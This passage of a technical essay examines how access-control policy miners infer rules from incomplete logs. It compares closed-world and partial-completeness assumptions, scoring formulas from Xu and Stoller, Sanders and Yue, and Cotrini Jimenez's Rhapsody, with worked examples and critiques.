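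AMIE uses the assumption to score rules. Take the rule "people live in the country of which they are citizens", and suppose (with invented numbers) that it makes predictions about 100 people. For 30 of them the knowledge base already contains the predicted country. For 20 it contains only a different country, and for 50 it contains no country of residence. The usual score divides the confirmed predictions by all predictions:

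standard confidence = 30 / 100 = 30%.

This counts the 50 unknown cases against the rule, as a closed-world reader would. Under partial completeness, the score ignores them:

partial-completeness confidence = 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%.

Galárraga and colleagues tested both scores on YAGO2, a knowledge base with about 948,000 facts. They checked predictions that were not yet in it against a later version, and checked samples of 30 by hand when the later version did not settle the matter. The 30 best rules by standard confidence made 113,000 new predictions, of which 32% were correct. The ten best rules by the new score made 135,000, of which 39% were correct. Partial closure clearly helped to find rules that go beyond the data, but roughly two in three predictions were still wrong. The researchers suggest using such rules to pick candidate facts for a person to check. This error rate would be a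 serious problem for a miner that turned each prediction directly into a permission.

The assumption is safest for relations that have one value per subject, such as a date of birth. Galárraga and colleagues measure how close a relation comes to this by dividing the number of subjects that have a value by the number of recorded facts. Birth dates score 1. In the university described earlier, where 10,000 students may each open five courses, the relation "may open" scores 10,000 / 50,000, or 0.2. Knowing one course that a student may open is little help in judging whether there are others.

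Relations with low scores can still satisfy the assumption if the data comes from a suitable source. Galárraga and colleagues note that a knowledge base extracted from a single source usually contains either all of a subject's values or none. In access control, the equivalent is a form on which a manager lists everything a new employee may use. A log of use, by contrast, grows one action at a time, so it will often contain only some of a person's permissions.

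An equivalent for access logs must also specify what counts as the subject, and the 48-user example shows how much depends on this.

- With the user as the subject, the assumption is that the log contains all the permissions of anyone who appears in it at all. The example has only one permission, so this settles nothing about the 32 users who never appear.
- With the permission as the subject, the assumption is that the log contains everyone who holds a permission once it contains anyone who does. This amounts to the full closed-world assumption, because 16 users hold the permission.
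- With groups of users who share a country and a job, the assumption is that a group is complete once any member appears. The log then closes the US engineers, since four of the eight are in it, and the other four count as forbidden. The French technicians and US secretaries remain open because neither group has an entry.

| Assumption | Conclusion about the 32 unlogged users | Wrong against the enforced policy | Wrong against the intended policy |
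|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 32 forbidden | 4 | 12 |
| Complete for each group that appears | 4 forbidden, 28 unknown | 0 | 4 |
| Complete for each user who appears | 32 unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Open world | 32 unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Everything unlogged is permitted | 32 permitted | 28 | 20 |

Closing by group leads to four conclusions. All four are correct for the enforced policy, which let in the other four US engineers only as exceptions, but they are wrong for the intended policy.

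Specific knowledge about part of a log is a better basis for closing it. Pellissier Tanon, Stepanova and colleagues (2018), in *Completeness-aware Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs*, propose judging rules mined from a collection of facts by using information about where the collection is complete or incomplete. Without such information, they warn, a program can wrongly infer, for example, that all artists have won an award. An organisation may have similar information about its permissions. If it knows that exactly six people may approve the payroll, and six names appear among the legitimate approvals, the analyst can close that part of the log. If only four names appear, two approvers are missing and the list must stay open. There may be no such number for emergency access to patient records, and a year with few requests gives little reason to close that part of the log.

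### Not forbidden, or expressly allowed

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright addressed a related gap in moral and legal rules in *Norm and Action* (1963), where he distinguished two senses of permission. An act is *weakly permitted* if no rule forbids it. It is *strongly permitted* if, in addition, the authority that makes the rules has considered it and decided to allow it. Suppose a hospital's rules expressly allow pharmacists to open the drugs register but do not mention photographing a page of it. Opening the register is strongly permitted, but photographing a page is only weakly permitted.

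Under default deny, weak permission has no effect. The software refuses any request that no rule grants, so every legitimate log entry reflects an express grant. An express grant still falls slightly short of von Wright's strong permission, because a rule can cover cases its author never considered. For example, if a rule covers everyone in France, an entry by a technician there doesn't show that the rule's author had thought about technicians.

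A permission can also follow from a duty. In *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, a person may do whatever they must do. If the pharmacist has to do the stocktaking in December and can't do it without opening the register, then she may open the register, even if no log has ever shown her doing so. The reverse doesn't hold, since permission to open the register doesn't oblige her to open it. We can therefore use a list of people's duties to decide some unlogged requests without assuming anything about what their absence from the log means.

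Moral philosophers use *closure principles* to settle whether acts that no rule mentions are permitted. John Mikhail set out the two main ones in 2011. The *natural liberty* principle permits whatever no rule expressly forbids, and the *residual prohibition* principle forbids whatever no rule expressly permits. Both look like Reiter's convention applied to different lists. Treating a list of prohibitions as complete gives natural liberty, and treating a list of permissions as complete gives residual prohibition. A log of successful actions resembles a list of permissions, which may be part of why "not in the log, so not allowed" sounds natural.

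### The mice and the green barn

In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) tested what people assume about actions not covered by the few rules they have learned. They predicted that people taught prohibitions would infer natural liberty (whatever is not forbidden is allowed) and that people taught permissions would infer residual prohibition (whatever is not allowed is forbidden). Several experiments supported these predictions.

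Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated the design with 80 adults and published the numbers in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023). Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the other mice the only two rules in the rule book. Half of the participants learned that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half learned that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 6, whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn, has to visit it, or is forbidden to.

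| Average rating of visiting the green barn (1 to 6) | After two permissions | After two prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 1.93 | 5.74 |
| Forbidden | 5.02 | 1.52 |
| Obligatory | 1.34 | 2.36 |

The effect is very large for such a small change in wording. In both groups, the complete rule book contains nothing against visiting the green barn, so the visit is weakly permitted in von Wright's terms. But the people who had learned permissions mostly rated it as forbidden.

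Another 40 adults learned that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. On average, they rated visits to the green barn 4.02 for permissible and 2.68 for forbidden. Stegall and colleagues read this as natural liberty, but the permissibility average does not differ reliably from the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The permissibility ratings also had a standard deviation of 2.27, close to the maximum possible with that average. Most of the adults must have answered near one end of the scale or the other, so the average does not show how much they disagreed.

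Children aged four to six answered yes-or-no versions of the questions. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said that going into the green barn was not okay, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said it was not okay, so they were stricter than the adults. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports results from 115 adults and 120 children of the same ages. Adults and children again broadly followed the two closure principles, but children who had learned prohibitions gave restrictive answers until about age five. This sample may overlap with the earlier one, because Stegall and colleagues were still collecting data and aiming for 120 children, so it may not be an independent replication. Stegall and colleagues also suggest that adults in cultures with stricter social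 norms might infer less freedom from a list of obligations.

In making their prediction, Nichols and Gaus assumed that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative examples. If mice could visit every barn except the blue one, a helpful teacher would forbid the blue barn. Naming the red and yellow barns as allowed makes more sense if the others are off limits. The listener can learn something about the green barn from its omission because the teacher chose which barns to mention.

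No teacher chose the entries in an access log. Suppose a camera in the farmyard films one mouse entering the red barn and another entering the yellow barn. If the mice always obey the rules, the film shows that both barns are allowed, just as the older mouse's examples did. But it gives much less reason to think that the green barn is off limits, because the mice may just have gone where the grain was. An analyst who assumes that anything missing from a log is forbidden is making an inference that depends on a teacher having chosen the examples. That inference is more reasonable for a list of permissions that an administrator wrote to show a new employee what the job allows.

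Nichols and Gaus also taught some participants one permission and one prohibition. These participants still tended to treat unmentioned actions as permitted, though less so when an action could cause harm. An analyst who reasoned the same way might become more lenient after switching from a log of only successful requests to one that also records refusals, even if the new entries were irrelevant to the request in question.

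## How do policy miners weigh granting too much against granting too little?

A policy miner has to output a policy that covers requests that aren't in the log. If the policy refused all unlogged requests, it would just copy the log. Miners commonly compromise by scoring candidate policies, with one penalty for granting unlogged requests and another for refusing logged ones, and keeping the candidate with the best score. How far the chosen policy goes beyond the log depends on the sizes of the penalties.

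### Xu and Stoller's policy score

Xu and Stoller score a whole policy by adding three terms, and a lower total is better:

policy score = size + *w*ₒ × (over-assignments / number of users) + *w*ᵤ × (under-assignments, weighted by frequency)

Both kinds of error are measured against the log, and the analyst chooses the weights *w*ₒ and *w*ᵤ. Size is the number of elements in the written rules, where each attribute value, operation and condition linking a user to a resource counts as one unless the analyst weights them differently.

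Xu and Stoller include policy size because usability studies have found shorter policies easier to manage. But size is also the only term that can make it better to grant an unlogged request. A policy that lists the logged requests one by one has no errors of either kind, so it scores worse than a shorter policy only because of its length.

With frequency weighting, refusing a request that makes up 2% of the log entries adds 0.02 × *w*ᵤ to the score. Refusing a request that occurs once in a million entries adds almost nothing, even if that one use was an emergency. Xu and Stoller use relative frequencies so that the analyst doesn't have to change *w*ᵤ when the log covers a longer period.

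They divide over-assignments by the number of users for a similar reason. With *w*ₒ = 35, an unlogged grant carries a penalty of 0.35 in an organisation of 100 people and 0.0035 in one of 10,000. In the larger organisation, shortening the rules by one element offsets 285 unlogged grants. That makes sense if good rules cover more people in larger organisations. However, the harm one person could do with access to a register of controlled drugs doesn't shrink when the hospital hires more staff.

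### The gradebook example

In Xu and Stoller's gradebook example, the three log entries cover everything the original policy permits except the teaching assistant reading scores.

The miner starts from a logged request and looks for attributes that the user and the resource share. Here, the lecturer and the gradebook belong to the same department, and the lecturer teaches the gradebook's course. It builds two rules from these matches. One lets lecturers and students add scores if they teach the course and belong to its department. The other lets lecturers who meet the same conditions add and read scores. The miner then drops the lecturer and department requirements from the second rule. This leaves the original rule, which makes the first rule redundant and gives the assistant the missing permission.

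(The pseudocode in the paper would not allow this. It accepts a shorter rule at this step only if the log contains everything the rule grants. The example and the text of the paper do allow it.)

The policy score shows why the shorter rule is attractive. If the university has 20 users and *w*ₒ is 22.5, each unlogged grant adds a penalty of 1.125.

| Candidate policy | Size | Unlogged grants | Score |
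|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who teaches the course may add scores, and lecturers who teach it may read them | 7 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Anyone who teaches the course may add and read scores | 4 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Everyone may add and read scores | 3 | 37 | 44.6 |

The miner selects the middle policy because it saves three elements for a penalty of 1.125. The calculation does not take into account whether assistants should read scores. Even if the university wanted to stop them from reading scores, the same three entries could appear in the log, and the miner would select the same policy.

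### Scoring one rule at a time

The number of possible policies is far too large to score them all, so Xu and Stoller's miner builds a policy rule by rule. For most of this work it uses a second score, for which higher is better:

rule score = (logged requests newly covered / size of rule) × (1 − *w*′ × unlogged share of the rule's grants)

The first factor favours short rules that cover a lot of the log. The second lowers the score of rules with over-assignments. With *w*′ = 2, for example, a rule scores zero if half the requests it grants are unlogged.

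In the gradebook example, the rule "lecturers who teach the course may add and read scores" has five elements and covers two logged requests, so it scores 2/5 = 0.40. Without the word "lecturers", it has four elements and covers all three logged requests and one unlogged request. Its score is then 3/4 × (1 − *w*′/4), which is 0.56 if *w*′ is 1 but only 0.33 if *w*′ is 2.25. If this comparison decides which rule is kept, the assistant gets the fourth permission only at the lower weight. Xu and Stoller don't give the weight they used in the example. In their experiments *w*′ is a tenth of *w*ₒ, which makes it 2.25 for the table above. The policy score in that table favoured the general rule, so the two scores can disagree about the same permission.

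Sanders and Yue (2019) point out in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* that the formula in Xu and Stoller's paper divides a rule's unlogged grants by everything the rule grants, while their published code divides them by the number of logged requests the rule newly covers. The code's penalty is therefore at least as large as the paper's.

### Scores that ignore length

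The λ-distance, which Molloy, Park and Chari (2012), in *Generative models for access control policies*, introduced for mining roles, has no term for size. As Sanders and Yue describe it,

λ-distance = under-assignments + λ × over-assignments.

With λ = 5, granting one unlogged request counts as much as refusing five logged ones. An exact copy of the log has a distance of zero, the smallest possible, for any λ. A miner that minimises this distance therefore grants unlogged requests only when something prevents it from copying the log exactly. In role mining, the obstacle is a limited number of roles. *Role Mining with User Attribution Using Generative Models*, an IBM patent (Chari, Molloy and Park, 2015), describes a program that uses a statistical model to propose a set of roles. The program then adjusts who holds each role and what each role permits, to reduce a distance of this kind. When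 the input is a log, it also weights each permission by how often each user exercises it.

Sanders and Yue's own *C-score* compares candidate rules using proportions. At each step, the miner looks at the log entries that no chosen rule covers yet and calculates

C-score = share of those entries that the rule covers + ω × (1 − over-assignments / all possible requests).

Here a possible request is any valid combination of attribute values, including circumstances such as the user's location. A higher score is better. Sanders and Yue leave out size because they consider short rules less important when a program maintains the policy.

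The proportions determine how many unlogged grants one more covered log entry can offset. In a system with 30 million possible requests, 100,000 log entries still to cover and ω set to 1, covering one more entry is worth 1/100,000, the same as avoiding 300 unlogged grants. When only 100 entries remain, each is worth 300,000 unlogged grants. The miner can therefore accept much looser rules late in the process than at the start, even though the unlogged requests have not changed.

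According to the formula, raising ω should produce tighter policies, but Sanders and Yue report the opposite. Suppose one rule covers 60% of the remaining entries with over-assignments equal to 30% of all possible requests, and another covers 40% with 5%. With ω = 0.1, the looser rule scores higher, 0.67 to 0.495. With ω = 10, the tighter one does, 9.9 to 7.6. Yet when Sanders and Yue raised ω from 0.1 to 10, the share of unused requests that their policies granted rose from 5% to 99.8%. They also write that a lower ω favours more specific rules. Perhaps the experiments applied the weight to coverage, or used the reciprocal of ω. Anyone using the C-score should check which way the weight works first.

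### One price for every unlogged request

None of these scores distinguishes one unlogged request from another. In Cotrini Jimenez's example with 48 users, adding the four unlogged US engineers to the 16 logged users increases the λ-distance by 4λ, and so does adding the four French technicians. But the organisation wants all of those engineers and none of the technicians to have the permission.

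A score that gives every unlogged grant the same penalty assumes that all unlogged requests are equally likely to be forbidden and equally harmful if granted. It also assumes that refusing them does no harm. Only refusals of logged requests count as under-assignments, so a policy can refuse every unlogged request without penalty. This is a mild form of the closed-world assumption, in which an unlogged grant counts as a mistake but the miner may accept it in exchange for a shorter policy or better coverage of the log.

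A different approach is to limit the share of unlogged requests in each rule. Bui, Stoller and Li, in *Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Incomplete and Noisy Data*, compared this with a penalty like Xu and Stoller's. They were mining policies that refer to chains of relationships, such as letting project members read documents about their project. The limit, α, works as follows:

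unlogged requests that the rule grants / all requests that the rule grants ≤ α

The limit has no effect on a rule whose unlogged grants fall below it. It still worked better than the penalty on three policies with incomplete logs, although Bui and colleagues had expected the opposite because the penalty responds to the exact number of these grants. The average similarity between the mined and original policies was 0.97 with the limit and 0.89 with the penalty. The similarity between the permissions each miner added and those that were really missing was 0.89 with the limit and 0.67 with the penalty. Bui and colleagues' explanation is that a miner should try to add the right permissions rather than as few as possible.

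The limit still doesn't separate right permissions from wrong ones. In the gradebook example, the correct rule grants four requests, one of them unlogged. In the 48-user example, the rule "anyone in France" grants 16, four of them unlogged. In both cases 25% of the granted requests are unlogged, so any value of α either allows both rules or blocks both, although the university wants its assistant to read scores and the other organisation does not want its technicians to have access. Cotrini Jimenez designed the miner Rhapsody to avoid rules that perform well overall but badly for a group such as the technicians.

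Bui and colleagues also gave their miners some recorded refusals, and no rule could permit a request that had been refused. A single refusal of a French technician would have blocked the rule "anyone in France", whatever the value of α.

### Results on synthetic logs

Xu and Stoller had no real logs with matching attribute data, so they tested their miner on logs generated from policies they already knew. Four were handwritten policies for a university, a hospital, project management and an online video service, each with 6 to about 11 rules. They also generated random policies with 20 rules. They made some requests much more frequent than others, then made the logs less complete by keeping requests with probability proportional to their frequency, so rare requests tended to disappear first, as they would in a short log.

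To compare a mined policy with the original, Xu and Stoller divided the number of requests that both policies grant by the number that at least one of them grants. The result is 1 if the policies grant the same requests and 0 if they have none in common. A policy that just copies a log with 60% of the entitlements scores 0.6. Their miner scored 0.95 on average from logs that complete.

Excessive grants accounted for very little of the remaining difference. When logs were at least 60% complete, less than 3% of what the mined policies granted was absent from the original policy. From complete logs, the miner recovered all four handwritten policies exactly. It reached 0.99 on the random policies, with rules 17% smaller than the originals.

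Recovering a policy is hard even from a complete log, because the miner has no list of forbidden requests. Xu and Stoller also tried Progol, a program for inductive logic programming, in its mode for learning from positive examples. On complete logs of the four handwritten policies, its similarity ranged from 0.37 for the hospital and project management policies to 0.93 for the video service policy. Turning that mode off made no difference, so it probably wasn't the cause of the low scores. Xu and Stoller also tried a score adapted from inductive logic programming in their own miner, and it did worse than the rule score above.

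These are good results, but the tests suited the miner. Xu and Stoller wrote the handwritten policies as short sets of rules in the same language as the miner's output. When a request fitted a short rule but was missing from the log, the original policy often permitted it, so a preference for short rules was usually right. A real organisation's policy may contain exceptions that people added over many years and never wrote down as rules. The miner also benefited because Xu and Stoller knew how complete each log was and set the weights accordingly.

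### A weight that depends on the answer

If a log contains nearly all entitlements, most unlogged requests must be forbidden, and a miner should pay a high price for granting them. If the log is missing many entitlements, the price should be lower. In their experiments, Xu and Stoller therefore used

*w*ₒ = 50*c* − 15,

where *c* is log completeness. The weight is 35 for a complete log, 15 at 60% completeness and zero at 30%. Below 30% it is negative, which would reward the miner for granting unlogged requests. The results they describe are for logs at 60% and above, so they presumably chose the formula with that range in mind.

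Completeness depends on the unknown policy, so nobody would know its exact value for a real log. Xu and Stoller acknowledge this but argue that a rough estimate is enough. They tested estimates from 70% to 90% when the true value was 80%, so *w*ₒ ranged from 20 to 30. The mined policy's similarity to the original varied by 0.04 for the university, by 0.02 for the hospital and not at all for project management.

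That is reassuring for an analyst whose estimate is within ten percentage points, but the uncertainty can be much larger. In the university described earlier, the same log could be 100% or 5% complete, depending on which courses students may open. The formula gives a weight of 35 in the first case and −12.5 in the second.

Using the correct completeness value doesn't guarantee that a miner will find the right rule. In the 48-user example, the log contains 80% of what the enforced policy grants and 57% of what the intended policy grants. The table compares rule scores at both values, counting the operation as one element.

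| Rule | Logged users covered | Unlogged users covered | Size | Score at *c* = 57% | Score at *c* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in France | 12 | 4 | 2 | 3.96 | 2.25 |
| French engineers, managers and secretaries | 12 | 0 | 5 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Any engineer | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2.19 | 0.67 |

An analyst can use the right completeness for their purpose and still choose a rule that gets the French technicians wrong. An analyst who wants to recover the enforced policy would use 80%. The rule that leaves out the technicians then scores highest, by a small margin, although the enforced policy lets them in. An analyst who wants the intended policy would use 57%, and the rule that includes the technicians then scores highest, although the intended policy keeps them out.

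The organisation in this example is invented, and small changes in the numbers would change the result. But the analyst would still need to know which entitlements are missing from the log, and completeness measures only how many are missing.

### What each mistake costs

The scores above count errors, but an administrator cares about the consequences of those errors. A wrongful refusal usually lasts only until the user reports it, while a wrongful permission can stay in place until an audit or until someone misuses it. Sanders and Yue point out that the risk from an unnecessary permission grows for as long as the permission exists.

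A simple rule for one unlogged request takes this into account. Let

- *p* be the probability that the organisation would want to permit the request;
- *q* be the probability that the user will make the request before the next policy review, if it is one the organisation would permit;
- *d* be the cost of a wrongful refusal, including the delay and the administrator's time;
- *h* be the expected harm from leaving a wrongful permission in place until the next review.

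Assuming that the user reports a wrongful refusal and the administrator corrects it after the first attempt, refusing by default has an expected cost of *p* × *q* × *d*. Granting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *h*. The administrator should refuse if

*p* × *q* × *d* < (1 − *p*) × *h*.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a hospital would want a pharmacist to have a certain permission. A wrongful refusal would cost £100, and a wrongful permission would cause £50 of expected harm a year. Granting the permission has an expected cost of 0.1 × £50 = £5. Refusing it has an expected cost of 0.9 × £100 × *q* = £90 × *q*, where *q* is the chance that she will need the permission this year. If *q* is below about 5.6%, refusing is cheaper, even though the hospital would probably approve the permission.

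Rearranging the formula gives the confidence that the administrator needs before granting the permission, which is *h* / (*h* + *q* × *d*).

| Chance that the user will make the request this year (*q*) | Confidence needed to grant it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 98% |

Refusing a rare request may do irreversible harm, for example when a doctor needs a patient's record in an emergency and no one can correct the refusal in time. With *d* at £100,000 and the other costs unchanged, a 1% chance of needing access would justify granting it at any confidence above about 5%.

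The rule also underestimates the harm of refusing people who don't complain. If US secretaries assume that asking for access is pointless, the organisation loses the benefit every time they would have used it, and the administrator never hears about it.

The scores replace most of these quantities with constants. Xu and Stoller's policy score measures demand for a request by its frequency in the log. This effectively sets *q* to zero for every unlogged request, so the score doesn't penalize wrongly refusing one. The administrator could better estimate *q* from job descriptions or schedules, and *h* from how sensitive the resource is, but a log of permitted actions contains none of this information.

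### Miners that use language models

Some recent work uses large language models to find rules. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, define the task as finding a small policy that permits exactly the known authorisations, which they say may come from logs. Under this definition, every unlogged request is forbidden, so the fourth permission in the gradebook example would count as an error.

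The definition is harmless in their experiments because they generated complete tables of permissions for 15 users and 15 resources, so a missing permission really was a refusal. They gave the models the same information in several formats. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost perfectly when each line gave a user's attributes, a resource's attributes and the decision, including refusals. When it received only lists of who could use each resource, with the attributes listed separately, its results were erratic and poor in two of the five test cases.

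The layout may matter as much as the missing refusals, because the model also did worse on some cases when it received a full table of permissions and refusals with the attributes listed separately. More and Sural asked a model to try again when its accuracy or precision was below 90%, or when it wrote one rule per permission, and kept the better answer, which makes all the results look better than they would from a single attempt. In one prompt, they explicitly forbid the model from turning any recorded refusal into a permission. This is sensible for a complete table, but if someone had filled in the table from a log and marked every unlogged request as a refusal, the instruction would stop the miner from permitting anything beyond the log.

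Newer models may handle larger tables than the ones More and Sural tested in 2025, but a better model would only follow this definition more accurately.

Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, give language models a smaller role. In their system, LANTERN, a language model writes the code that reads an organisation's data files, a conventional program based on Xu and Stoller's algorithm finds the rules, and a language model explains them in plain English. They chose this design after trying to have a language model do everything, which worked reasonably well up to about 400 log entries but became unreliable beyond about 500.

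Kumar and colleagues write that a good policy should cover all the logged accesses "but no additional ones". They report coverage, the share of logged permissions that the mined policy grants, which was between 97% and 100% on five benchmark datasets. A policy that granted every request would have 100% coverage, but they don't report how many unlogged requests their policies granted.

In Kumar and colleagues' comparison of methods, the number of rules LANTERN produced fell from 13 on a log of 600 entries to 2 on a log of 10,000, still with full coverage. They take a falling number of rules as a sign of more concise policies. That could be right, but two rules that grant far too much would produce the same figures.

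The plain-English summaries might help catch such rules. A dean who reads that every student may open every gradebook will know something is wrong, even if the rule covers the whole log.

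## When does a log support a rule that grants more than it shows?

In Cotrini Jimenez's 48-user example, the rules "anyone in France" and "any engineer" each let in four people who do not appear in the log. The four let in by the France rule are all the French technicians, while the four let in by the engineer rule are half of the US engineers, and the other half do appear in the log. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018), where ABAC means attribute-based access control, presented a miner called Rhapsody that treats these two cases differently. Rhapsody accepts a rule only if the log contains enough entries from every sizeable group that the rule lets in.

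### What confidence misses

Many miners judge a rule by its *confidence*, the share of the requests it covers that the log records as authorised:

confidence = logged authorised requests that the rule covers / all requests that the rule covers

"Anyone in France" covers 16 users, 12 of them in the log, so its confidence is 12/16 = 0.75. "Any engineer" covers 12 users, 8 of them in the log, so its confidence is 8/12, or about 0.67. A miner that ranks rules by confidence therefore places the France rule, which lets in the technicians, above the engineer rule.

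Cotrini Jimenez considers four other common measures, and the French rule does better on those too. All of them depend on the same counts: how many requests the rule covers, how many of those the log records as authorised, and the two totals for the whole organisation. These counts don't show where the gaps fall. Suppose three French users in each job had used the permission, instead of all four in three of the jobs. The French rule would have the same scores, but the log would support it much more strongly.

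Confidence also counts a refusal the same as a blank, since neither adds to the numerator. APRIORI-SD and APRIORI-C, two older programs that choose rules by measures of this kind, accept "anyone in France" even if the log shows that the system refused every French technician.

### Reliability

A *refinement* of a rule adds conditions that pick out a group among the people the rule covers. For example, "technicians in France" is a refinement of "anyone in France". Cotrini Jimenez calls a rule *overly permissive* if one of its refinements covers at least *T* requests but has a confidence below *K*. The administrator chooses *T*, the size at which a group starts to matter, and *K*, the share of the group that must appear in the log.

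The *reliability* of a rule is the lowest confidence among the rule itself and all its refinements that cover at least *T* requests. Reliability is at least *K* exactly when the rule's own confidence is at least *K* and the rule is not overly permissive.

In the example, the smallest group of users who share a country and job has four members, so Cotrini Jimenez sets *T* to 4. He sets *K* to 0.3, just below the share of all users who appear in the log (16/48).

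| Rule or refinement | Users | In the log | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anyone in France** | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| French engineers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| French managers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| French secretaries | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Any engineer** | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| French engineers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| US engineers | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

Rhapsody rejects the French rule, which has a reliability of 0 because of the technicians, and accepts the engineer rule, which has a reliability of 0.5.

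Accepting the second rule relies on Cotrini Jimenez's stated assumption that people with the same attribute values generally do the same work, so they should have the same permissions. If half of the US engineers use a permission, the other half should have it too. The opposite assumption, that a group's entries are complete once any member appears, would deny the permission to the other four US engineers.

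### From the log to a policy

Rhapsody works in three stages.

1. It lists every rule that covers at least *T* requests, and counts how many requests each rule covers and how many of those the log records as authorised. It does this with Apriori, a standard program for finding combinations that occur often. Adding a condition never makes a rule cover more requests, so once a rule falls below *T*, Apriori can skip all its refinements.
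2. It removes each rule that has a refinement on the list with a confidence below *K*, as well as rules whose own confidence is below *K*. It also removes any rule that covers even one recorded refusal.
3. Where two of the remaining rules cover exactly the same requests, it removes the longer one.

Cotrini Jimenez proves that the output contains every rule that passes these tests and no others. Many rule learners lack this guarantee because they build a rule one condition at a time, always adding the condition that looks best at that point, so they can miss a good rule whose conditions look poor separately. But the proof only concerns how the rules relate to the log, and doesn't show that the organisation wants to permit what the rules grant.

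The third stage can even extend a policy in a way that the reliability test does not check. Cotrini Jimenez gives the example of a firm whose programmers are all Italian, where "all programmers" is a better rule than "all Italian programmers". The two rules cover the same people today. When the firm hires a Swedish programmer, only the shorter rule will let her in, and the log contains nothing about non-Italian programmers.

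In the 48-user example, five rules pass: any engineer, French engineers, US engineers, French managers and French secretaries. The second and third are redundant because the first covers them. An optional final step removes such rules by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring rule until the chosen rules cover all the logged uses. This leaves any engineer, French managers and French secretaries, which is the 20-user policy compared earlier with the intended policy. Its only errors are eight under-assignments, because it leaves out the eight US secretaries whom the intended policy admits.

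This result depends on how the log handles old refusals. In the example, the system at first refused the four US engineers who now appear as authorised. Rhapsody's input lists authorised and refused requests separately, and no request can be on both lists, so somebody has to decide that the later approval replaces the earlier refusal.

Suppose also that one of the other four US engineers had tried to use the permission, been refused and not complained. Both "any engineer" and "US engineers" would then cover a recorded refusal, so Rhapsody would discard them. The policy would cover only the 12 French users, and the four US engineers who already use the permission would lose it. The veto works well if every refusal reflects what the organisation wants, but here one mistaken refusal would deny the permission to all eight US engineers.

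### Should a miner refuse groups with no entries?

Rhapsody leaves out the US secretaries, although the organisation wants to let them in. Cotrini Jimenez argues that a miner should leave out a sizeable group that has no entries, because no miner can determine from the log whether the intended policy admits it. Wrongly granting access is more dangerous than wrongly refusing it. Requests from the group must also be infrequent, since none appear in the log, so the administrator will spend little time correcting any wrong refusals.

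The first step is right. The French technicians and the US secretaries look the same in the log, but the intended policy treats them differently. The step from "no entries" to "few requests" is less secure. It works for the technicians, who could have used the permission at any time and didn't. But the secretaries have never had the permission. By Cotrini Jimenez's own account, people generally go only to resources they have access to, so the secretaries may have stayed away because they knew the system would refuse them. They might well request access if the organisation announced that it was revising its rules.

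In the cost rule given earlier, this argument concerns *q*, the chance that someone will make the request, and has little to do with *p*, the chance that the organisation would want to permit it. A low *q* is usually a good reason to refuse by default. Differences in *q* also explain why Rhapsody treats the four unlogged US engineers differently from the secretaries. None of these people appear in the log, but half of the engineers' colleagues do, so the engineers seem more likely to need the permission.

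Cotrini Jimenez says that a miner should score lower for admitting the US secretaries, even though the intended policy also admits them, because the log contains no evidence for admitting them. He therefore rejects the intended policy as the standard for testing miners. His own test, universal cross-validation, penalizes a miner for grants outside the log.

This is a reasonable way to compare miners, since a miner that guesses may be right about the secretaries and then wrongly admit the technicians. But it changes the target from what the organisation permits to what the log supports. An organisation that adopted Rhapsody's policy would still refuse eight people it wants to admit, and the test would not count this as the miner's error.

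A log can also support, in Rhapsody's sense, a rule that is wrong. Suppose the organisation had made exceptions for four US engineers because of a particular project, and wanted to keep the other four out. The log would be the same, and Rhapsody would still admit all eight.

### How much support is enough?

Small changes to *T* and *K* can reverse the answer. With *T* = 5 instead of 4, the group of French technicians is too small to count, so the reliability of "anyone in France" rises from 0 to 0.75. Rhapsody's policy then admits 24 people, including all four technicians. With *T* at 4 and *K* raised to 0.6, Rhapsody rejects both "any engineer" and "US engineers", leaving a policy that covers only the 12 French users.

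Cotrini Jimenez recommends trying many values of *T* and *K* and keeping those that produce the best policies in tests. In his experiments, the best *T* was around 1% of all possible requests, and the best *K* was around the share of all possible requests that the log records as authorised.

These values set a fairly low standard of evidence when the log is sparse. Each test on the first Amazon dataset concerned one resource and more than 12,000 users, so *T* would be about 120. Fewer than 7% of users had requested the resource, so *K* would be below 0.07. A group of 120 employees passes if nine of them appear in the log, and the rule then also grants the resource to the other 111. Roughly, the log supports the rule here if every sizeable group uses the resource at least as much as the average employee.

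That comparison with the average makes it hard for Rhapsody to find permissions that everybody holds. If some groups use a permission more than average, others must use it less, and any of those that is large enough will cause Rhapsody to reject the rule "everyone may". For example, if a lab is open to all students but used mainly by computer scientists, Rhapsody would tend to produce a rule that grants access to computer scientists instead of to all students.

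The answer also depends on which attributes the organisation records. Suppose the personnel data for the 48 users included the city, and the four US engineers in the log worked in Boston while the other four worked in Denver. "Engineers in Denver" would be a refinement that covers four people with a confidence of 0, so "any engineer" would fail, even though nobody's behaviour or permissions had changed.

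If the data included employee numbers and *T* were 1, each person would be a separate group. Every rule that grants anything unlogged would then have a reliability of 0, and Rhapsody's rules would grant only what the log shows. Rhapsody can generalise only because *T* and the available attributes prevent it from testing rules on such small groups.

### Results on the Amazon and ETH logs

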